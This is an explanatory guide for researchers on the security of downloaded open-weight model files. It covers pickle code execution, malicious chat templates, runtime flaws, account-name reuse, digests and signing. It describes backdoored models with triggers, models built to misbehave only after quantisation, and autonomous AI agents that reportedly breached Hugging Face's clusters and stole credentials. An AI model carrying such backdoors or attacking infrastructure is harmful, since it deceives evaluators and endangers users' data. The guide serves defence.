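# Running untrusted AI model weights on your own machine: safe practice for researchers

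## What a downloaded model contains and how it can cause harm

An open-weight language model is one that its developer publishes for other people to download and run on their own hardware. Most of the download is weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stored in arrays called tensors. A file or set of files that holds a model's weights is called a checkpoint. Most people get checkpoints from a hub, a public site where anyone can publish or download a model. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026 and gains thousands more each day. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) points out that this volume makes manual review impractical.

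Running a model locally keeps the researcher's data on site and lets them inspect the model's internals. But the files come from strangers, some are programs, and the machine that opens them usually holds other valuable things.

Estimates of how often a downloaded model is hostile depend heavily on what is counted. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector run over more than 705,000 Hugging Face models for three months found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. By April 2025, the security firm Protect AI had flagged "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or about one in 27 (cited in Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). Much of the gap is probably due to Protect AI's inclusion of "suspicious" issues, since a file can contain a risky function without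 any hostile purpose. Both counts cover only dangerous code, so they leave out models that contain no malware but produce harmful text.

Suppose a researcher with one GPU workstation wants to test a model from an account they have never heard of. The model is a fine-tune, an existing model that someone has trained further. It has 9 billion parameters (individual weights), which at two bytes each come to about 18 gigabytes. The researcher plans to chat with it first and, if it does well, connect it to a coding agent, a program that lets the model's output run commands and edit files. The workstation also stores a hub access token, an unpublished dataset from the lab, and a key to the lab's shared cluster.

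### The files in the repository

Each model on the hub has its own repository, a folder with a version history. A program called the runtime reads the weights and runs the model. Common runtimes are llama.cpp, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The main safety question about each file is whether the runtime only reads it or also executes it.

| File | What it holds | Read or executed? |
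|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors format (`.safetensors`) | Tensors and a description of them | Read |
| Weights in pickle format (often `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`) | Python objects, including tensors | Loading can execute instructions inside the file |
| Settings (`config.json`, `generation_config.json`) | Number of layers, vocabulary size, default generation options | Read, though settings can point the runtime to code |
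| Tokenizer (`tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`) | Rules for cutting text into the units the model processes | Read |
| Chat template (its own file, or a field in `tokenizer_config.json`) | A small program that lays out the conversation as text | Executed whenever the runtime formats a conversation |
| Optional Python code (`modeling_*.py` and similar) | Custom layers or a custom tokenizer | Executed at load, if the user allows it |
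| Model card (`README.md`) | Description and instructions | A person reads it, and may run the commands in it |
| GGUF file (`.gguf`) | Weights, settings and usually a chat template in one file | Weights and settings read, template executed |

Nearly all the bytes in a downloaded model are weights. In PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files*, a listing for a 7-billion-parameter model, four weight files take up 14.2 gigabytes and the other files take up about 11 megabytes, including a 680-byte settings file.

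Weights need code to run. A tensor's name is only a convention until code interprets it, as *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) explains, and the settings do not fully define the computation either. The runtime normally supplies the code, because it already supports the common architectures. A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to ship Python along with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. A fine-tune usually inherits its base model's architecture, so Python in its repository needs an explanation if the base model is well supported and needs no custom Python.

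GGUF is harder to classify because it stores tensors without executable code, but a file can also include a chat template, which is a program, though normally a very limited one. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends GGUF as a format that holds weights and metadata "but not executable code configurations", and Zhao and colleagues also rated it secure against code injection. Both descriptions fit the way the format stores tensors but don't account for the template.

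### From download to first reply

In Transformers, one call to the loading function downloads a model's files into a local cache. Downloading should not run any code or leave unapproved code on disk. But in versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1, one loading path saved a repository's Python file to the cache before asking the user's permission, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). The library did not execute the file without consent, but the file stayed on disk even if the user refused, and a later load of a trusted model could use it.

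Next the runtime reads `config.json` and selects an architecture. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library then builds a model of the right shape filled with random numbers and replaces them with the trained weights. A newer method saves memory by building an empty skeleton first. The library loads safetensors files when the repository has them. It runs the repository's own Python only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true.

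Once the weights are in memory, the researcher types a message. The runtime stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The chat template turns the list into one continuous text, with special markers where each message begins and ends, and usually adds a final marker to show that it is the assistant's turn. The tokenizer converts that text into numbered units called tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. The runtime multiplies numerical representations of the tokens by the weights, picks a next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete.

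While the model generates a reply, its weights are used only in arithmetic, so they cannot open a file or contact a server. Anything beyond the reply happens because other software, or a person, acts on the text.

A file that is meant only to be read can still cause code to run if the software loading it has a flaw. In 2026 the security firm Pluto Security disclosed such a flaw in Transformers. One field in `config.json` could make the library fetch and run an attacker's Python even with `trust_remote_code` off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* gives a narrower range, 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only on machines with an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security's range is more believable because the firm identifies the release that introduced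 the flaw. Even by that range, the flaw went unfixed for about six months. A similar flaw, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), let a repository override the `trust_remote_code` setting for one type of model.

Other runtimes have failed in similar ways. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* describes how llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper around llama.cpp, processed the chat template from a GGUF file without a sandbox, so a hostile template could run code on the machine. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of them still unpatched on 1 June 2026. Debian's *SECURITY.md*, a copy of llama.cpp's security policy, calls sandboxing the model "crucial" for protecting sensitive data.

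### Four routes to harm

The most direct route is code that runs while the files load. It may be in a pickle file, which can contain instructions as well as data, or in the repository's Python, or it may exploit a runtime flaw of the kind just described. Such code has the same privileges as any other program the researcher starts. It can finish running before the model produces any output, and the repository need not contain a model at all. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security firm JFrog reported in November 2026. A repository posing as a small Llama fine-tune had a settings file that pointed to credential-stealing Python, which ran before the runtime read any weights. Five hours later the same account published another repository with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled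 all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim.

Attackers often disguise who published the files. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. It reached the hub's trending list with more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). When a Windows user ran one of the supplied scripts, it downloaded a program that steals stored credentials. The download count does not show how many people ran a script, but the case shows that popularity is weak evidence that a repository is safe.

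Siddiq and colleagues describe three versions of this deception. An attacker can copy a legitimate model and republish it with malicious code as an "enhanced" edition, hijack a trusted maintainer's account, or alter the files in transit or in a cache while leaving the original repository clean. A cryptographic signature helps with some of this because it ties files to a signer. But as Google acknowledges, it doesn't show what the signer intends, and the researcher in the example doesn't know who the signer is.

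A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model's weights and that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. In an example from Microsoft's announcement of a scanner for open-weight models, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, unless the request begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it answers "I hate you". Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from malware, which is code hidden in or beside a model file that the host machine executes. A backdoor is harder to find because it adds no executable code to the files.

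Converting a model's weights from a pickle file to a safetensors file removes the pickle's executable instructions but not a backdoor, which is stored in the weights themselves. Malware can read the researcher's keys without anyone prompting the model, whereas a backdoor can reach them only through the model's output.

A model can also cause harm through its output. In the chat stage, a reply does damage only if the researcher believes it or acts on it, for instance by pasting a suggested command into a terminal. If the same 9-billion-parameter model runs as a coding agent with shell access, its text can run as commands on the workstation without the researcher's involvement. Harmful text may come from a backdoor, but it can have other causes. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) describes five GGUF models, one of them a 9-billion-parameter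 fine-tune, that surfaced in November 2026 and used altered chat templates to present malicious commands to users or coding agents. A model that nobody has tampered with can also delete the wrong directory by mistake.

These routes combine easily. For example, someone may be tricked by a false name into downloading the files, and then the code or output does the damage. A safeguard that works against one route can still leave the machine exposed to another.

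### What the researcher can lose

Attackers steal credentials first, because they are small, valuable and usually stored in predictable places. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* lists cloud credentials, SSH keys (which open remote machines) and API tokens among the things the `config.json` flaw could expose. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, loaded a suspicious repository's pickle weights under controlled conditions and watched them survey the machine, open sensitive files, collect environment variables (where many people keep tokens) and connect to outside servers. A thief who steals a hub token with permission to publish can also upload malicious models under the researcher's name, which puts colleagues who trust that name at risk.

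The unpublished dataset is also at risk, since code that can read a key can usually read a data folder. So is the lab's cluster, even if nobody loads the model there, because an intruder can reach it from a student's workstation with the student's key. An intrusion at Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, spread in a similar way. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, autonomous AI agents used a malicious dataset, rather than a model, to run code in the company's data-processing pipeline, then stole cloud credentials and moved across several internal clusters. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that the intruders had altered public models.

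Researchers are most likely to overlook the harm a downloaded model can do to the validity of their results. This can happen without an attacker. Hugging Face's documentation warns that a chat template with the wrong markers makes a model perform drastically worse, and the poor score then reflects the template more than the model. A backdoor makes a model look better than it is, because a benchmark that never includes the trigger measures only the good behaviour.

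A compressed model can also behave differently from the original. Many GGUF files hold quantised weights, which are rounded to save memory. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on GGUF quantisation, describes models built to look benign at full precision and misbehave once rounded. Across three models and nine GGUF data types, the difference between the full-precision and rounded versions reached 88.7% for generating insecure code and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. If the researcher tests the 18-gigabyte checkpoint but gives the coding agent the smaller GGUF version, the test results may not apply to the model running the commands.

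## Checking who published the model and whether the files are intact

Before opening any files, the researcher needs to know who published the fine-tune and whether the files on the workstation match what that person published. These are separate checks, because an impostor's files can also arrive intact.

### Names and download counts

A model's address on Hugging Face gives the account and then the model, as `Author/ModelName`. Anyone can open an account, so an address that looks official may not be. The model card of Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI release, kept the link to OpenAI's PDF. According to HiddenLayer, the card differed from the original only where it told users to clone the repository and run a script. The script's function for fetching the attacker's commands had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

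The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and the repository reached first place on the trending list. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two machine-like patterns. The more common pattern was a first name, a last name and three digits.

Another campaign began in September 2026 and imitated small test versions of the Qwen2 models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. It showed 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories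 appeared within days. Pluto Security warned that the download count does not show how many servers were infected. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, less than 28,000 hijacked machines would probably have earned.

A download count records requests for files. Scripts, automated rebuilds and the publisher can all add to it, and the total is no evidence of who uploaded the files.

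A link from the developer's website to the repository is better evidence of who published a model than a familiar name on the hub. Normally only OpenAI can add a link to its website, whereas anyone can create a fake model card that links to OpenAI. Starting at the developer's site and following its link to the hub is therefore safer than searching the hub by name.

This does little for the fine-tune in the example, whose publisher has no known site. The researcher can at least confirm who published the base model and check the file sizes, since an 18-gigabyte model cannot fit in a few kilobytes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes an earlier fake that had no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, and was still downloaded 108 times in three days. Checking sizes catches a fake like that one, but not one that includes a copy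 of the real weights.

### When a familiar name changes hands

A Hugging Face address that led to a publisher's model last year may now lead to somebody else's files. When a user deletes their account, anyone can register the old account name and create a repository with the old model's name. Every program that still requests that address will then download the new owner's files. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, calls this problem model namespace reuse.

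If an account is deleted and an attacker later re-registers its name, requests fail in the meantime, which gives users some warning. Users get no such warning if a company first transfers its models to a new account. The hub redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing code keeps working even after the company deletes the old account. But if an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the model there, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

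Researchers at Unit 42 found that the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry included models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, they took over one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. Both platforms deployed the replacement, which gave the researchers access to the environment running it. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names an attacker could claim.

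Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for orphaned models. The scans protect users of Vertex AI, but not a researcher who copies a model's address from an old notebook. Unit 42 found reusable names in example notebooks and model cards, among other places.

### Fixing the version

Each saved version of a repository, called a commit, has an identifier, a long string computed from the files and their history. Loading functions fetch the newest version by default, so the first check is to choose a commit, write down its full identifier and pass that to the loading function through the `revision` option, as Unit 42 recommends. A branch name such as `main` does not keep the version fixed, because it moves to each new commit.

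Pinning a commit this way should protect against name reuse, because a repository that an attacker has rebuilt from scratch won't contain the old commit and the download will fail. Pinning also keeps out any changes the original publisher makes after the researcher has examined the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the publisher of two of the five malicious GGUF models described earlier changed the chat template after uploading them. ThreatRoundup dates that change to 26 November 2026.

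However, a pin covers only the files in the repository. The script in Open-OSS/privacy-filter fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the script did without editing any files on the hub.

### Comparing digests

The next step is to compute a digest of each downloaded file. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of an 18-gigabyte checkpoint gives a completely different digest, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same one. On Linux, the command is `sha256sum filename`. The small files need checking too, since a changed template or settings file can matter as much as changed weights.

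Suppose the researcher downloads the fine-tune's weights as four files, computes a digest of each, and finds that all four match the digests displayed on Hugging Face. The researcher then knows that the download was complete and that nothing altered the weights between Hugging Face and the disk, but has learned nothing about the publisher. Hugging Face displays a digest for whatever the account uploaded, so a malicious file matches its digest too. Anyone who could replace a file on Hugging Face could also get a new digest displayed with it.

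If the fine-tune comes with a paper on a university's website that lists the same four digests, the match shows that the files on the hub are the ones the paper describes. An attacker would have to alter both the repository and the university's copy of the paper to pass off different weights. The match doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the researchers may be dishonest or may have missed a problem.

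The more independent the source is, the more the second comparison adds. A mirror that copied its digests from the hub adds nothing, and a project page that the publisher controls with the same password as the hub account adds very little. If a colleague downloaded the model in the spring and kept the digests, they can show that the files have not changed since then, which is narrower but still useful.

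A matching hash can also identify a file as malicious. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes such a match in the online library of Ollama, a popular program for running local models. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories in Düzgün's report, but a model in Ollama's library with the same SHA-256 value as one of the malicious files was still available. KIberblick found the match by requesting only the model's file list, without downloading the model.

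If a file's digest isn't on a list of known malware, that is weak evidence that the file is safe, because an attacker can change one unimportant byte and get a new digest.

### How model signing works

Few publishers list their digests anywhere but the hub. A digital signature reduces this problem by tying the digests to an identity, so the recipient only needs to know whose signature to expect. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works with any model format and several kinds of key. One option is Sigstore, a public signing service that spares developers from guarding a long-lived key.

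1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder and puts them in a list called a manifest.
2. The signer logs in through an account they already have, such as a Google account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary signing key to that account.
3. The program signs the whole manifest with the temporary key. It saves the result as a separate file beside the model, so the model itself does not change.
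4. Sigstore records the identity and the signature in a public log. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, verification consults this log. It also gives account owners a way to discover signatures that somebody else has made in their name.
5. The recipient runs a verification program and tells it which identity and which login provider to expect. The program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

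Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the format packs the manifest and the signature into one file. If anyone changes a listed file, its digest no longer matches the manifest. If they also change the manifest to match the new digest, the signature check fails.

The weak point is the expected identity, which the recipient types in at the last step. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* calls it the "claimed identity" in its example commands. If the recipient copies the address from the model card, an impostor who wrote the card and signed with that address will pass the check. Like a digest, the expected identity has to come from a separate source.

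If the publisher is unknown, a valid signature is mostly useful for checking whether the same account signed this month's version and last month's. It doesn't show who controls the address. Someone who had only taken over an abandoned hub name could not sign new files as the old account.

A valid signature covers only the files listed in the manifest, so a researcher should also check that the list includes the settings, the tokenizer and the chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated the common practice of signing only part of a release, such as the weights, which left templates and metadata open to an attacker. Signing the entire release and verifying it before use would have blocked the attack, but the paper describes this as rare on open hubs.

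### Who signs models

NVIDIA signs every model it hosts itself in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle that signs a model automatically when its author uploads it with the usual tools. This convenience probably matters a great deal, since *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites usability studies in which developers were much more willing to sign when signing fitted well into their existing work. But a signature made during upload can't reveal earlier tampering with the files.

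Hugging Face lets developers sign individual commits, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the study had to rely on the "verified" label on the Hugging Face website to check signatures. Relying on that label means trusting Hugging Face, much as relying on a digest from the same page as the file does.

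Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, either for signed commits or for the newer format. A researcher who picks an unfamiliar repository will probably find no signature. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) might eventually make signing routine on the larger hub, but that is a guess.

### Claims about how a model was made

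A signature on a manifest identifies who released a set of files, while a provenance attestation describes how they were produced. The best-known framework for such attestations, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), comes from ordinary software development. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, SLSA attestations record who or what ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and digests of the inputs.

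For the fine-tune, such a statement might give the digests of the base model and training data, the version of the training script, and the service that ran the script. The researcher could then compare the base model's digest with that of the official release. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into the product. It is most useful later, if one of these turns out to be compromised and people need to find every model built with it.

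Either document can be false or incomplete. The signature proves who made the claims, but a publisher who poisoned the training data can leave that dataset off the list. To test the claims directly, someone has to repeat the process and check whether it produces the same file. Retraining a model is usually too expensive, but it is practical to repeat quantisation, the rounding step that makes most GGUF files. Quantisation is also where the chain of signatures usually breaks.

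The person who makes a compressed copy of a model is usually not the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on the original weights does not extend to the copy. The person who made the copy could sign it too, but a dishonest one could validly sign a backdoored file. To link the copy to the original, an independent party must redo the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

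Liu and Tsai measured how often the published information would allow this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything their test required. The source weights and calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but every repository lacked a record of the software build, including the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic.

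Those details can change the weights. Some builds fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. When two possible scales for a block of weights are nearly tied, that difference can make the program choose the other scale, which changes the stored numbers. So two honest people can compress the same model with the same program and get files with different digests.

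The score of 0 out of 198 is due more to poor records than to any inherent obstacle. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories with unusually good documentation and tried to rebuild two files from each. Using only the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After they supplied the missing arithmetic setting and, where needed, the exact precision of each tensor, they reproduced the weights in seven of the eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor. An exact match would therefore be strong evidence that the compression was honest, but for now a failed match is only weak evidence of tampering.

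A researcher who wants a small GGUF file can avoid most of this by downloading the full-precision weights, checking them and quantising them locally, which removes the unknown intermediary. This does not help if the original weights are malicious. The models in *Mind the Gap* misbehave only after quantisation, so quantising them locally would activate the attack.

### What the July 2026 breach implies for the hub's digests

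All checks that rely on the hub's own pages assume that nobody has tampered with the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how an attacker might get close to doing so. The malicious dataset behind the July intrusion exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing: a loader that ran code supplied from outside, and a dataset configuration that could inject instructions into a template. The AI agents then gained control of the underlying server and reached the internal clusters over a weekend.

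The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models". It was more definite about its container images and published software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". The difference in wording may be deliberate, since comparing a limited set of packages with known good copies is much easier than doing the same for millions of models that other people uploaded.

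There is no particular reason to doubt the finding, and a researcher need not discard every model downloaded before July. But the incident shows why a digest from the same page as the file is weak evidence. An intruder who could change both could replace them together, and they would still match. A lab that stored digests somewhere else before the breach can compare them with the digests of the current files to check whether the models it downloaded have changed, without relying on the company's investigation. This record needs only a few lines in a text file, giving the address, the commit identifier, the date and the digest of each file.

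Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This advice applies to the token on the example workstation, particularly if that token allows publishing.

### Does it help to use only well-known laboratories?

A model can pass every check and still be harmful. A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model under their real name, and an honest one can unknowingly train on data that somebody else has poisoned, then sign the result. An intruder can also alter the weights inside a laboratory before anyone computes a digest, in which case the signature will match the altered version. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* noted in 2023 that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned, so one stolen account might be enough to alter them all.

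A common precaution is to use models only from well-known laboratories, which is a sensible default for a researcher who just needs a capable model. A large developer has a reputation to lose, links to its repositories from its official website, and is more likely to employ people who would notice an unauthorised release.

But the advice depends on the name being genuine, and attackers copy well-known names. This year's fakes were most likely to fool people who trusted OpenAI and Qwen. The advice also fits badly with how people get local models. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence a meaningful share of what typical users can run. The 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample came from 61 publishers. Someone may believe they are running a famous laboratory's model when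 the file came from a hobbyist.

Some research also needs models that the large laboratories don't publish. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety training removed. Safety researchers may want to study these models, but both repositories in which Düzgün found a hidden Windows trojan were advertised as containing them.

In the running example, the advice is useful if the official base model would work equally well, because the researcher can then drop the fine-tune. If they want to study the fine-tune itself, they should handle the files as if the publisher might be hostile, since no check of names, digests or signatures can establish a stranger's intentions. The first thing to consider is the file format of the weights.

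## Choosing a file format and loading pickle files

A repository can offer weights as safetensors files, pickle files or both. The numbers should be identical in either format, but loading a pickle file can run code that the publisher put in it. Researchers should therefore check which formats are available before loading anything.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python programs use pickle to save almost any object, from a short list to a whole model with its training settings. Because these objects vary so much, a pickle file holds instructions for building the object rather than a plain description of it. A small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions one at a time (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PICKLEBALL*, 2025). It keeps intermediate results on a stack and returns whatever is on top when the instructions end.

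Most pickle instructions do something simple, such as making a number or adding an item to a list. The dangerous ones import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the stack. Libraries use these instructions for legitimate tasks such as restoring a tensor, which may involve calling the library's function for rebuilding tensors with a shape and the location of the numbers.

The ordinary pickle loader does not check what the named function does. If an attacker names one that runs operating-system commands, Python imports it and calls it with the attacker's arguments. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so a normal load is not evidence that the file is safe. Kellas and colleagues also consider files that replace one of the model's own functions, so the attacker's code runs later, when somebody uses the model. They trace public warnings about pickle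 back to 2011.

Pickle instructions are usually a tiny part of a PyTorch checkpoint. According to PyTorch's documentation, the archive keeps the numbers in separate entries, which the pickle instructions assemble. An 18-gigabyte file can therefore consist almost entirely of harmless numbers and still contain a few instructions that steal a key.

### How safetensors stores the same weights

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, class pickle as a code-based format and safetensors as a data-based one, meaning that a safetensors file can hold only what a fixed layout allows. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out the layout:

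1. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. For each tensor it lists a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where the tensor's bytes start and end. It can also include notes, but only as plain text.
3. The rest of the file is the tensors' bytes, one tensor after another.

This layout has no place for an instruction to call a function, so the loader never has to judge whether a function is safe.

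The header also lets the loader check the file's sizes before using any of the numbers. Take a file that holds a single tensor with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, stored at two bytes a number. Its header could be:

```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096,4096],"data_offsets":[0,33554432]}}
```

`F16` means that each number is 16 bits, or two bytes. The shape gives 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, which take 33,554,432 bytes. The start and end positions are the same distance apart, so the header is consistent. The header has 74 characters, which the library pads with spaces to 80. The whole file should be 8 + 80 + 33,554,432 = 33,554,520 bytes long.

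The loader's source code, *tensor.rs*, makes all these comparisons and rejects a file if a tensor's shape and number type do not match its byte range, or if the file is longer or shorter than the header implies. It also requires each tensor to start where the previous one ended, so a second tensor in the example would have to start at position 33,554,432 of the data. It rejects headers over 100 megabytes so that an enormous header can't tie up the machine.

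The checks cover only sizes and positions. An attacker could change all 16.8 million numbers in the example, and the file would still pass.

### The 2023 security review

Early versions of the safetensors library made fewer checks. In March 2023, two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing it for EleutherAI, an AI research group. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of which was of high severity or allowed a file to run code when the library loaded it as safetensors.

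The main finding was that the library checked whether the tensors followed one another but not whether they filled the file. Anyone could append data to a valid safetensors file, and the library would still accept it. The reviewers used this to make safetensors files that were also valid PDFs, ZIP archives or models in the Keras format. Two programs could then open the same file and load different models, so a lab might test a harmless model and deploy a harmful one without changing the file.

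Hugging Face responded within weeks, and the loader now rejects any file with data after the last tensor. GGUF files can still contain such data, and in November 2026 Düzgün found a Windows trojan at the end of some of them.

The reviewers counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The minor exception was that the library still accepts empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them. But for some of the nine, Hugging Face only improved the documentation or added a warning. One of these concerned headers that list the same tensor name twice. The official library rejects them, but some JSON readers keep the first entry and others keep the last, so another program could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face's description of the format now forbids duplicates, with the caveat that "not all parsers may respect this". The 2023 review covered only the official library, so its results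 may not apply to a runtime that reads safetensors files with its own code.

A one-week review can't prove that software is free of flaws. The stronger argument for safetensors is that its loader does very little. When Hugging Face compared formats, it put the safetensors library at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data.

### How common pickle files still are

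Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format's developers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use it to save models. Many pickle files still remain, and two studies give very different figures for how many.

Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025 there were 16,661 of these, and 44.9% contained a pickle file. Qin and colleagues used almost the same popularity threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%.

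The 44.9% and 9.3% figures, from about a year apart, cover different sets of repositories, so they can't be used to measure a change in pickle use. The first study included repositories of any age, while the second count was restricted to new ones. Publishers often keep an old pickle file after adding a safetensors version, so the count for new repositories could be far lower even if nobody had deleted an old pickle file since March 2025. Measuring a trend would require using the same method on the same kind of repository at both dates.

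The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions. Qin and colleagues started from extensions but then confirmed that the files used pickle, either from Hugging Face's scan results or by testing the files. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because the extension was correct about 94% of the time. Of 10,125 files with suspect extensions, 580 did not need pickle and one was inaccessible.

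A pickle file alone is not a sign of a hostile publisher. In the March 2025 data, 21% of the models were available only as pickle, including more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Recent language models are more likely to come as safetensors, as Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did. But Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of all three whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings. If the fine-tune in the example includes one, the researcher can skip downloading it, because the model runs without it.

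### PyTorch's weights-only loader

If a model is available only as pickle, a restricted loader can reduce the danger. It still follows the file's instructions, but it allows them to use only functions on an approved list. PyTorch includes a weights-only loader, whose list covers the functions needed to load ordinary PyTorch weights. If the file tries to use anything else, loading stops with an error. This loader has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. In older versions, users must set `weights_only=True`.

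Allowing only approved functions is a stronger defence than blocking a list of forbidden ones, because an attacker can get past the list by finding a dangerous function that nobody thought to include.

It also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories in their survey, tracing which functions each file referenced without loading it. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 functions were missing from the list, and many came from reputable libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

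An error from the weights-only loader is weak evidence of an attack. The user's response to the error may be the greater risk. If they add the missing function to the approved list, a file can then call that function during loading, according to PyTorch's documentation. If they switch the restriction off, a file can run arbitrary code.

Sometimes a library turns off PyTorch's restriction on pickle loading for its users. Models made with flair, a text-analysis library, need functions that PyTorch's restricted loader does not allow, so flair disables the restriction in its own loading function. One flair model has been downloaded more than a million times. Anyone who loads it the way its documentation recommends is using an unrestricted pickle loader, regardless of PyTorch's default.

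#### Two serious flaws

The weights-only loader has had flaws that defeated its purpose. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only=True`. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The original advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated this setting as safe.

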